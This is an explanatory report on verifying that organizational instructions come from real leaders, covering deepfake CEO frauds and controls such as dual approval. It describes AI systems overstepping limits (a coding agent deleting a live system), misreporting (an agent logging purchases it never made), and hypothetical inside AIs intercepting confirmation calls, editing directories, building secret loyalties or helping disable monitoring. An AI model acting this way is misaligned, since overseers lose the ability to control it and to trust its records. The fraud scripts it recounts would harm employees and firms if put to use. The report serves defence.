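# How to verify that an organization's instructions come from its leaders and not from an AI system

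## Three ways an AI could take over a leader's authority

Verifying an instruction means finding out whether the leader it names issued it, whether it arrived unchanged, and whether it reflects a decision that leader made. Companies, banks and armies have long used checks such as signatures, passwords and a telephone call before a large payment. Many of these checks rely on a particular person being hard to imitate, and AI systems have made imitation much easier. Software can write in an executive's style, speak in a voice clone (a synthetic voice built from recordings of one person) or join a video call as a deepfake (synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person). AI systems also work inside organizations, where they draft messages, manage calendars and act through their own accounts, so an order may not be what a leader issued or decided even when nobody has impersonated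 that leader.

Most of the evidence on these checks comes from fraud, especially business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a fake or hijacked business identity to order a payment or a disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Stupidity* (Lewis, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors in New York charged three men in November 2026 over an AI impersonation scheme that allegedly took $129 million. Lessons from fraud only partly apply to an AI system acting on its own inside an organization. Such a system would have better access than a fraudster, who usually works from outside and leaves with the money, and it would have no need to leave.

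### One payment order, from decision to execution

Suppose the chief executive of a mid-sized manufacturer reads a briefing, talks to two colleagues and decides to pay a $2 million deposit on a second factory. She or an assistant then sends the finance director a message through the company's mail system, with an order to pay the seller $2 million by Thursday and the account to use. The finance director checks that a chief executive may order a payment of that size, and perhaps calls her to confirm. A clerk enters the order in the bank's portal, a second employee approves it, and the bank runs its own check before sending the money.

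An AI system could affect the instruction at almost every step. It might have written the briefing and left out a cheaper site. It might have drafted the message from a two-word note. Software with access to the mail system could change the account number after she presses send. The whole message could be a forgery, and a cloned voice could answer when the finance director rings. Finally, an AI tool that fills in the bank's form could enter the wrong payee.

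The finance director needs to know who sent the instruction, whether it was changed, whether the sender was allowed to give it, and whether the sender made the decision behind it.

Authentication means checking that a message comes from the person it names. The *Glossary* for digital identity from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more narrowly, as the process by which someone proves possession and control of an "authenticator", such as a password or a security device, tied to an account. Under this definition, a successful login shows that somebody or something has the chief executive's password or device, but not that she is the one using it.

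A message has integrity if it has not changed since its author issued it. A digital signature protects integrity and helps with authentication. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a value from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. If one digit of an account number in the message changes, the check fails.

Authorization concerns whether the person named may give the instruction. A company can require dual control, which means two people must separately approve an action. It can also use delegation, a recorded grant of limited power to act for someone. That power may now be given to an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

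There is no equally settled technical term for whether the sender made the decision. The nearest in the glossary is "authentication intent", which requires the user to do something, such as press a button, so that malicious software cannot use a login without its owner's knowledge. A pressed button is some evidence that a person was there, but little evidence of whether she had thought about the factory.

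### Impersonation, alteration and substitution

In impersonation, an AI system or its user sends an instruction that falsely appears to come from a leader. For example, a finance director receives an order to pay $2 million, apparently from the chief executive, who has never heard of it. Because only the sender's identity is forged, the finance director will find nothing wrong by checking only whether the text was altered in transit and whether a chief executive may order such a payment.

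In alteration, an AI system or its user changes a real instruction before the recipient acts on it. The chief executive did order the deposit, but the order now names someone else's account. If the finance director rings her and asks only whether she sent the order that morning, she will truthfully answer yes. To catch the change, he has to read the amount and the account back to her.

In substitution, the leader issues orders under her own identity and credentials, but an AI system in effect makes the decision. For example, the chief executive might approve forty AI-drafted orders every morning without reading them, including the order for the factory deposit. Even then, she sent that order herself, nobody changed it, and she had the power to give it.

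The table gives the true answers in each case, which may differ from what the recipient sees.

| Question | Impersonation | Alteration | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Someone other than the leader | The leader | The leader, or an AI using her real account as she permits |
| Was it changed? | No | Yes | No |
| Was the sender allowed to order it? | The leader is; the real sender is not | Yes, as first written | Formally, yes |
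| Did the sender decide it? | The leader did not | Not in the form received | Not in substance |

Better passwords and signatures therefore do a great deal against impersonation and alteration and almost nothing against substitution.

An AI can make decisions for a company without taking over its leaders' authority. If the company has recorded that an AI agent may pay invoices of up to $10,000, its leaders have chosen to allow a $9,000 payment. The problem is influence that no record covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could fail catastrophically, distinguishes formal authority from practical influence, which a system may have through technical access beyond its authorization or by swaying the person who has the right to decide. Human approval helps only if the reviewer has enough information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice.

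Office rules can also shift authority without any change in the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how machine outputs acquire authority through an organization's procedures, even though the machine holds no office. For example, a rule that the finance team pays whatever the screening tool marks as approved would give the tool authority over payments. The shift can also be gradual. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety. It found that as AI agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to hand over. This finding is based on expert judgement and does not measure how often this happens.

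*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the term "passive loss of control" for the large-scale version, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors are doing the same. In "active" loss of control, an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight. Substitution can happen either way, and the finance director would see the same properly signed order.

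### What a recipient may reasonably believe

Whether the law treats a sender as authorized to give an order depends partly on appearances. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on acting for others, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority for an act when she reasonably believes, based on what the principal (the person or firm she acts for) has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to do it. Someone has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that they may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to the principal's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the two differ in whose reasonable belief counts, the agent's or the third party's.

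Suppose the chief executive privately tells her finance director to commit no more than $1 million, then introduces him to the factory's seller as the man handling the deal. He has actual authority up to $1 million. The seller doesn't know about the limit and may reasonably believe the director can agree to $2 million. If so, the director has apparent authority to agree to that amount, and the company may have to honour it. Under the Restatement, apparent authority doesn't automatically end when actual authority does, but lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority.

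An impostor cannot create apparent authority alone. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, states that apparent authority can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The principal must have caused the belief that the agent had authority, and the person relying on that belief must have had good reason to. An unexpected call to the seller in a cloned voice does not meet that test.

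The case is harder when the chief executive installed the AI assistant herself. If she has let it send orders from her account for a year, suppliers can cite her conduct as a reason for trusting those orders. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so applying agency law to software requires an analogy. Even so, a company that lets an AI system speak for its leader may be giving outsiders grounds to rely on messages the leader never saw.

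Under *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a section of New York's commercial code, a payment order can take effect as the customer's own "whether or not authorized". This applies only if the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instructions from the customer. Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments. A bank can therefore meet its legal duty without knowing whether the chief executive decided to make the payment.

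Unlike the seller or the bank, an employee is the organization's agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. An employee can stop to check where an order came from without being disobedient, because the check is how they find out whether that duty applies.

### Outside attackers and inside AI systems

An outside attacker, whether a person or an AI system, has no access to the organization's own systems and must fake a channel, such as a look-alike email address, a false caller number or a synthetic face on a video call. The attacker does not control the chief executive's real telephone, so a natural defence is out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a channel independent of the one it arrived on. This is usually done with a callback, in which the recipient rings the supposed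 sender on a number the recipient already had.

An inside AI system has legitimate or stolen access to the organization's mail, calendars, files or accounts, and may control several channels at once. Suppose the finance director receives an order by mail in the chief executive's name and looks up her number in the staff directory to confirm it. If the AI system can edit the directory, his call may reach a voice clone. If it manages her calendar, it can send the order while she is on a plane. It could also delete a reply in which she questions the order before he sees it. An auditor who later compares the order with the approvals log may be comparing two records that the same system wrote. Dual control is also weaker when both approvers rely on the same AI-written summary.

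The line between outside and inside attackers is blurry. A criminal who steals the password to one mailbox is already partly inside, and business email compromise often begins that way. How well any check works depends on which systems the attacker can read and which it can change.

Bollinger and colleagues similarly distinguish two threats. One is an AI agent that escapes the environment it started in and gathers resources on its own. In June 2026, they judged that this required capabilities AI systems had not fully demonstrated. The other, which they call institutional compromise, is an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed but that pursues its task beyond the limits its operators intended. They think existing capabilities are enough for this threat and that it deserves attention first. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that already had access to a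 live system, so it did not need to forge an order. In December 2025, it deleted and rebuilt that system to fix a bug, causing a 13-hour outage.

### Why some researchers expect worse

Concern about a large-scale takeover of authority rests on arguments about future AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers who can refuse to fire and civil servants who can refuse to sign. A leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal only to him no longer needs their consent.

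Forethought describes two more dangers. First, AI systems could have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution. The head of an AI company could order an AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations, including those eventually used by armies and ministries. Second, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought cites experimental "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as early evidence that secret loyalties are possible. It acknowledges that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that all three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than existed then.

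These coups are mostly the work of people. The orders come from the real leader, and a perfect signature would only confirm that. A recipient who can refuse the orders protects the public in such a case, and automation removes that recipient. AI systems could also act for themselves. If they only pretended to be loyal, a coup might succeed until they took power from the person who had used them.

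*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one version. The head of a fictional company has private access to an AI model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. He asks it whether it could make the company's future systems secretly loyal to him. To do this, it needs certain databases opened and some monitoring switched off. He already holds many of the permissions, and he gets the rest from a few compliant employees by telling them he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. The employees could easily have authenticated the instruction, because he had decided on it and given it himself, but the reason he gave them was false.

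The government later sets up an oversight committee whose members vote on company decisions. The AI, by now more persuasive than any human, talks them out of taking firmer control. Eventually, the president legally remains in office but has no real power, while the chief executive decides matters in advance. This is close to substitution at the scale of a state, although a human still directs the AI.

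The chief executive succeeds in this story only if his company has a commanding lead, developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, and nobody can reliably check which goals the systems have. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the last two assumptions are in tension. Its team members' guesses at the probability that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI does not take over by itself first. The tenfold spread within one team shows how little there is to base these guesses on.

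Even if the rest of the scenario is wrong, a chief executive who controls a loyal AI would look basically the same from outside as an AI that is exploiting a chief executive. Staff who see only the orders could not tell which one they were working for. The AI Futures Project's proposed remedies include separating duties and requiring several people to approve sensitive access, with the chief executive bound by the same rules.

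### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI system covertly running an organization by itself. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident of any kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at the level needed for loss of control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still rated these capabilities insufficient, but noted growing evidence of AI systems using limited abilities to undermine control.

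Those assessments concern AI that escapes human control with no clear way to regain it. An AI would need much less capability to steer one inattentive executive or the payments of one small firm. A takeover that stayed hidden would also never become a public case, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence against dramatic takeovers than against quiet ones.

Some AI systems openly run small businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the shops and cafés of Andon Labs, where a lead AI agent acts as chief executive and other agents handle purchasing and customers. At one café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, the AI hired two workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The workers know that their instructions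 come from an AI system and which company answers for it, so this is extensive delegation rather than substitution. The AI's records can still mislead. When about 25 journalists flooded one Andon Labs agent with requests, it recorded purchases it had not made. A manager who relied on those records to check its work would have found nothing wrong.

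## What happened in known cases of AI impersonation

Most known cases are frauds by outside attackers who want a payment, and they follow a similar pattern. An employee who can move money gets a message in a leader's name about a confidential deal. A call that imitates the leader's voice, and sometimes face, makes the message convincing, and the attackers then supply an account number for the payment. The cases differ mainly in who noticed that something was wrong and how much money had been sent by then.

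### The US indictment of November 2026

The largest of these cases, the New York prosecution mentioned earlier, has not reached trial, so the prosecutors' account is untested and the three defendants are presumed innocent. On 5 November, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, including wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). Authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and the United States has requested their extradition.

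*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often through their accounting departments. Brinsa's blog post *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, which quotes the indictment, describes one opening message, an email that an employee of a New York investment bank received on 8 October 2024. The email appeared to come from the chief executive and began, "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on". It arrived through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer to ring about a compliance call later that day.

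Prosecutors say that after an email like this, the group would try to get the employee onto a phone or video call with the supposed chief executive. AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's face. The fake chief executive then sent the employee to the lawyer, played by another member of the group, who eventually said where to send the money.

This handover probably helped the group in two ways. The imitation of the chief executive, whose voice the employee might know, had to be convincing only on the first call, because the employee later discussed accounts and paperwork with a stranger. The lawyer also looked like a second source who could vouch for the deal. Brinsa reports that the group generally used the names of real attorneys at real firms, often among the 50 largest in the world, so an employee who searched for the name would probably find a genuine lawyer. To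 find out whether that lawyer was the person on the phone, the employee would have had to call the law firm on its published number and ask.

It is unclear how much AI the group needed to impersonate lawyers. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group used AI to look and sound like the lawyers too. But Soall, who allegedly played mostly British lawyers, kept a handwritten script for his calls, and an employee who has never spoken to a lawyer doesn't know what that lawyer sounds like.

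The script, titled "Lawyer Call", included an answer for an employee who wanted to involve a colleague. The lawyer was to say that the company being bought was listed on a stock exchange, so confidentiality mattered even more than usual, and to bring up insider trading. The lawyer was then to say that the chief executive had expected the employee to ask whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and that the answer was "not yet". An employee who believed this could not properly talk to anyone at work, and asking someone anyway would look like going behind the chief executive's back. Real acquisitions do require this kind of secrecy, so the request was not suspicious in itself.

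The New York employee believed the callers and authorized a wire of about $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the bank's back office, the staff who process payments after someone else has approved them, stopped it at the last moment. About a month later, according to prosecutors, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same approach. The callers deceived an employee there too, but nobody stopped the payment.

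As Brinsa notes, the indictment mentions the New York back office in half a sentence and does not explain why the staff stepped in. They may have been applying a rule about new payees, or one of them may have found the payment odd. The Rhode Island bank may have had a similar office that saw nothing wrong. The New York case shows that a company can still save its money after the person with authority to pay has been fooled, but not which procedure would do this reliably.

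An AI system inside the bank, with access to the chief executive's real mailbox, could have made the back office's job harder by emailing the payments staff in advance to say that an urgent wire was coming. The alleged fraudsters had to persuade one employee and hope that nobody else asked questions.

The Justice Department puts the total taken at more than $129 million but itemizes only six losses. These add up to about $31.9 million, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The largest was $11.6 million, from a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. A pet food company in Florida lost $5.2 million, a hospital system in Missouri $4.8 million, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts $4.6 million and a hospital system in California $3.0 million. The sixth loss was the Rhode Island bank's.

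The money went to accounts in nine countries, and the group converted it into cryptocurrency. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly handled the laundering. Bot Mutiny points out that the Justice Department's release does not name the AI tools, explain how the imitation worked or say whether anyone has recovered any money. Press accounts do not explain how the victims discovered the fraud.

Other companies received similar approaches at about the same time. *Targeted BEC Scam* (December 2024), by the email security company Mimecast, described a campaign aimed mainly at banks, financial firms and insurers in the United States and the United Kingdom. It also began with an electronic signature email and a fake lawyer, but the fake executive appeared last. The victim phoned the "lawyer", who told them to write to an address resembling the law firm's, and they received an invoice from that address. Someone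 then made a deepfake phone call posing as the chief executive or another person who could approve the payment. Mimecast thought the attackers might have known which law firms their targets already used. No public evidence connects this campaign to the three defendants.

The late call is clever because some companies require an executive to approve large invoices by telephone. A call that appears to come from the executive seems to meet that requirement, even though the attacker placed it.

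### Arup in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to fraudsters in 15 transfers. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account without naming the firm. The employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office and invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. A police officer said every other participant was an impersonation, Hong Kong Free Press reported. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to imitate them.

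The fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance. It could pass for a live meeting because the employee was expected only to listen and had no real exchange with anyone in it. The "chief financial officer" spent most of the time giving instructions and then left in a hurry. Further payment instructions came by instant message. In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, a police inspector explains that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them.

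Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put this aside, and realized he had been deceived only when he checked with the head office in the UK. The company began its own inquiries about a week after the first contact, and by then he had paid money into five local bank accounts. Checking with head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the entire loss.

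Colleagues might also have exposed the fraud, because several of them knew parts of the story. According to The Standard, other employees received instructions to attend the meeting, and the fraudsters contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. But these contacts also made the story more credible.

An Arup spokesperson told Prakash that none of the firm's internal systems had been compromised. The fraudsters could imitate the chief financial officer but did not control head office, so any genuine contact with it would expose them. This limits how far the case can be generalized, because an AI system that managed mail between the two offices could have intercepted the employee's question and answered it.

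On 20 May 2024, after the case had been publicized, a staff member of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone who also claimed to be a chief financial officer in the UK. They then held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, and the company lost almost HK$4 million. The Hong Kong Government reported that police again suspected the fraudsters had altered video from public sources.

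### Frauds that the target noticed

In the best-known early case, in 2019, the head of a UK energy firm took a call from someone he believed was the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent the money. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the firm, later said the victim had recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice.

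The caller rang again to say that the parent company had refunded the money, and then a third time to ask for another payment. The refund had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the victim refused, but the first payment was already gone. The insurer believed that software had produced the voice, but investigators had identified no suspects when the case became public. The claim that AI was involved therefore rests largely on the insurer's judgement.

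A second demand also exposed a fraud in Singapore. In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer. The director then joined a video call about a restructuring, with what appeared to be the chief executive and other colleagues, and sent about $499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and alerted the bank and the police. Authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong traced the money and held it.

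In both cases the target accepted the voice or the faces as real, then became suspicious because of the caller's next request. If the fraudsters had stopped after one payment, they might have had much longer to move the money.

A Ferrari executive became suspicious of an impersonator before paying anything. In July 2024, the executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition from an unfamiliar number. The sender claimed to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In a call that followed, the voice closely imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. An outside attacker was unlikely to know the answer, but an AI system that could read Vigna's messages might have found it if he had mentioned the book in them.

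### Impersonated US officials

Government cases have a different aim, which is to get into people's accounts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the recipients were current or former senior federal or state officials, or their contacts. The senders established a rapport, then sent a link that could give them access to the recipient's accounts, supposedly to move the conversation to another messaging service.

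A second alert, in December 2025, traced the activity back to 2023. It added White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress to the list of people impersonated, and officials' relatives and acquaintances to the list of targets. After moving the conversation to an encrypted app, an impostor might discuss a subject the target knew well or offer a meeting with a senior figure. Some impostors then asked for a copy of a passport, a transfer of money abroad or an introduction to someone else. Others asked for an authentication code, which would let them copy the target's contact list to their own device.

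The contact list and the hijacked account make the next impersonation easier. An impostor who messages a minister from a colleague's real account doesn't need to clone the colleague's voice, and if the minister calls back through that account, the impostor answers. The FBI did not publish how many victims there were or how much they lost in total, so the alerts are better evidence of what the impostors were trying to do than of how often they succeeded.

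### Loss figures and gaps in the record

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion. That is roughly $130,000 per complaint, far less than in most of the cases above, which became known partly because the sums were so large. The total covers every form of this fraud, and many of the complaints involve a hijacked mailbox or a false invoice, which require no AI, so it is a poor measure of fraud that uses voice clones or deepfakes.

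Counts that separate deepfakes from other fraud give very different impressions. The legislator whose question prompted the Hong Kong Government's reply cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in early 2024. The police, who had kept separate figures since 2023, had received three cases by the end of May 2024: a loan fraud in which a gang used face-swapping software, and the two cases of fake chief financial officers. Both counts could be right, since the study may include attempts that software blocked and nobody reported to the police. But a company can learn very little from a tenfold rise unless it knows what was counted and how many cases there were to begin with.

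Surveys find many more incidents than police records do. Markovic (2026), in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of heads of information security reported at least one incident in the previous year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. These incidents need not have involved any loss. The figures also leave out deepfakes that nobody noticed, and might include skilled human mimics mistaken for deepfakes. Totals from companies that sell detection software deserve even more caution, because these companies choose what to count and benefit when the threat looks large.

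Even in well-documented cases, the role of AI is often inferred. Arup confirmed that the voices and images were fake, and the Hong Kong police worked out where the material came from. The US indictment alleges the use of AI, but the Justice Department's announcement does not identify the software. A skilled human impersonator on a poor phone line could produce some of the same evidence. This uncertainty matters greatly for claims about how fast AI impersonation is growing, but little for an employee deciding whether to pay, because the same checks apply to a human impostor.

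The most important gap in the public record is failed attempts. If the group in the US case really did target thousands of companies, most of them presumably lost nothing, and their experience would show which checks work. Almost no failed attempts are public, apart from those on the New York bank and Ferrari. Victims can also stay silent to protect their reputation. Arup's name came out more than three months after the police received the report, and Greig notes that the FBI has asked other possible corporate victims of the alleged $129 million scheme to come forward.

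Known cases also over-represent impersonations that cost money, because a loss like HK$200 million will eventually show up in the accounts. If an impostor told an employee to share a file, drop an investigation or give a piece of software wider access, no money would be missing, and the employee might never have a reason to mention the instruction to the leader who supposedly gave it. An AI system acting on its own inside an organization could benefit from exactly these actions.

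| Case | Channel | Pretext | Sum | Check that was missing or worked | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York investment bank, 2024 (alleged) | E-signature email, then fake chief executive and lawyer | Confidential deal | About $2.85 million, not lost | Back office stopped the wire after approval | Back office stepped in; reason not public |
| Rhode Island bank, 2024 (alleged) | Same approach | Confidential deal | $2,684,580 | Nobody stopped the wire | Not public |
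| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | Email, recorded video conference, instant messages | Confidential transactions | HK$200 million | No contact with head office before paying | Employee checked with head office |
| Trading company, Hong Kong, 2024 | WhatsApp, video conference | Order from chief financial officer | Nearly HK$4 million | Not public | Not public |
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Telephone | Urgent payment to a supplier | €220,000 | Victim trusted the voice, but refused a second payment | Missing refund and Austrian number |
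| Multinational company, Singapore, 2025 | WhatsApp, video call | Restructuring | About $499,000, later traced and held | Director paid once, then alerted bank and police | Demand for another $1.4 million |
| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp, telephone | Secret acquisition | None | Personal question | Caller could not answer |
| US officials, 2023–2025 | Texts, AI voice messages, encrypted apps | Conversation with a senior official | No total published | Varied; no count of successes published | FBI alerts |

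## Limiting what a single instruction can do

In most of the frauds above, one employee could send a very large sum on what seemed to be one leader's word. An organization can change this by deciding in advance which instructions one person may give, which need a second approval and which must wait. These limits reduce the damage from a false order that nobody detects. Because they apply regardless of who or what is behind an order, they also help when an AI system has altered a real one, or has in effect made the decision for a leader who signs whatever it drafts.

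### Listing who may order what

A delegation-of-authority schedule lists kinds of decision, who may make each one, and usually a money limit. Public bodies often publish theirs. The *Scheme of Reservation & Delegation* (2026) of Stockport NHS Foundation Trust, an English hospital trust, starts with decisions that only the board may take, such as borrowing money. The chief executive holds every power that the board has neither kept nor given to a committee. Tables list the lowest level of staff who may exercise each power, and staff need the chief executive's written approval to pass a power further down.

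The trust requires more people to approve larger payments from its restricted charitable funds. The fund's manager and a divisional director must both approve payments up to £5,000, and a senior finance official must also approve those from £5,001 to £15,000. A committee decides on larger sums up to £49,999, and the board decides on anything above that. An employee who gets a call in the chief executive's voice demanding £30,000 from such a fund doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real, because the chief executive cannot order that payment alone.

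A payment under the limit can still be improper. In Queen Victoria Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Reservation of Powers and Scheme of Delegation* (2025), the power to spend comes from approved plans and budgets, and the limits only cap it. The finance director in the factory example could therefore ask which approved plan the $2 million deposit belongs to, since a fraudster's secret acquisition would not have one.

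The schedule also has to cover absences, since a leader is easier to impersonate when they can't be reached. Queen Victoria Hospital requires officials with delegated powers to document who covers for them whenever they are away for more than 48 hours. At Stockport, a nominated deputy acts for an absent chief executive. If both are away, two directors must ratify decisions at the chief executive's level.

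Staff need to know which version of the schedule is current. *Annex D* (Brittain, 2026) sets out the spending powers of England's NHS Counter Fraud Authority in a letter that replaces all earlier communication on the subject. An AI system with access to the organization's files could edit a schedule to give itself or an accomplice more power, so someone outside the finance and IT departments should keep a dated copy that those departments' systems cannot change.

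### Ranking instructions, including those that move no money

Organizations can rank instructions by how much harm a false one could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and whether the instruction comes with a demand for secrecy. This ranking covers orders that a money limit doesn't, such as an order to delete a folder. The table shows how the manufacturer in the earlier example might rank its instructions.

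| Instruction | Can the company undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a regular supplier $20,000 at its usual account | Often | One authorized person |
| Pay $2 million to a new payee | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Two approvers and a one-day hold |
| Give a person or AI agent access to the mail system | It can end the access but not recover copied mail | Two approvers, one of them responsible for the system, and an expiry date |
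| Delete records | Only if a backup survives | Two approvers, a hold and a separate backup |
| Dismiss an employee | Partly | Personnel department and a second manager |
| Change a money limit, an approver or a telephone number used for checks | Yes, but false orders may get through first | Board or committee approval, notice to those affected and a delay |

NIST already recommends controls of this kind for computer systems. Its catalogue of security controls, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, includes "dual authorization" for privileged commands, which ordinary users may not run, and for any other actions the organization chooses. A stricter NIST standard, quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, extends this to critical or sensitive technical and organizational operations that affect certain protected government information. Dismissing the only administrator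 who can read the access logs could reasonably count as such an operation.

The last row of the table needs the strictest rule, because an attacker who can change the rules can get past all the others. An impostor might first ask a junior employee to update the chief executive's telephone number, then order a payment a week later. The call to confirm the payment would go to the impostor. At Stockport, only the board can suspend the rules on delegation, and the audit committee reviews any suspension. The chief executive cannot waive the rules herself, so an impostor could not get them waived by imitating her on the telephone.

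Secrecy should move an instruction up the ranking, since it discourages the recipient from asking anyone else. Some orders are confidential for good reason, so a company can name two or three people in advance, perhaps its chief lawyer and the head of its audit committee, whom any employee may consult about any confidential order. Employees would then have someone to ask even if they were told, as in the script from the US case, that nobody else had signed the nondisclosure agreement yet.

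### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take up staff time and delay genuine orders. Let p be the chance that an order is false, L the loss if it is, e the share of false orders that the check catches, and c the cost of checking one order. Without the check, the expected loss per order is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − e), but the organization pays c every time. The check is therefore worth making when

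p × L × e > c.

Suppose a check costs $40 in staff time and catches 90% of false orders. If one order in 2,000 is false, the check is worth its cost when a false order could lose more than about $89,000 ($40 divided by 0.9/2,000). If one order in 20,000 is false, the threshold rises to about $889,000, which is still only about a third of the smallest loss that ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists from the US indictment.

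These values of p are only illustrations. Few companies could estimate their own p to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error in p changes the threshold tenfold. They can do better by setting a separate threshold for each kind of order. Perhaps one in 50 urgent, confidential orders to pay a new account is false. The threshold for those would then be about $2,200, so the company should check nearly all of them.

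L is the amount the company would lose, which may be less than the amount on the order. If a company expects to recover three-quarters of a misdirected payment, an $89,000 order puts only about $22,000 at risk. At p = 1/2,000, the check is then worth its cost only for orders above about $356,000. An irreversible payment puts the whole sum at risk, so its threshold stays at $89,000. The threshold should be lower for a loss that could bankrupt the company, because an average loss understates the harm of bankruptcy.

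An AI system inside the organization mostly affects e. If it can redirect the confirming call, a check that used to catch 90% of false orders might catch only 10%, and the threshold at p = 1/2,000 would rise from $89,000 to $800,000. Following the formula literally would then mean checking fewer orders. A better response is to find a check that the system cannot interfere with.

### Orders split into small ones

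An attacker who knows that the company checks payments above $89,000 can ask for $2 million in 25 payments of $80,000, each below the limit. Arup also sent a large sum in 15 transfers, though it is not publicly known whether the fraudsters were trying to stay under a limit.

The remedy is to limit totals as well as single orders. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (8th Cir. 2014), the bank let customers cap their total daily wires, and its software blocked anything above the cap. The customer, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property, declined the cap and lost $440,000 in a single wire.

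A patient attacker can stay under a daily cap by taking a little each day, so a company also needs a monthly cap on total payments across all payees and departments. Random checks help too. If the manufacturer checks one small payment in ten at random, and each check has a 90% chance of detecting a false order, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the 25 payments, though some of the money may already be gone.

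Requests for system access can be split in the same way. An AI agent might ask for read access to one folder on Monday and another on Tuesday, then for permission to send calendar invitations. Each request looks minor on its own, so whoever approves the next one should see everything the agent can already do.

### Dual control and independent approvers

Choice Escrow, the customer in that case, had also turned down dual control for its wires. In November 2009 it asked whether the bank could block wires to foreign banks. The bank said it could not and again recommended dual control. A manager at Choice refused because one colleague was often alone in the office, so dual control would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words". A virus later captured one employee's password and imitated her computer, which let the thief send the $440,000 to Cyprus in March 2010.

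Dual control would probably have stopped this theft, because the thief would have needed a second employee's login and an unexplained payment would have appeared in the approval queue. Neither protection would have worked if employees shared passwords.

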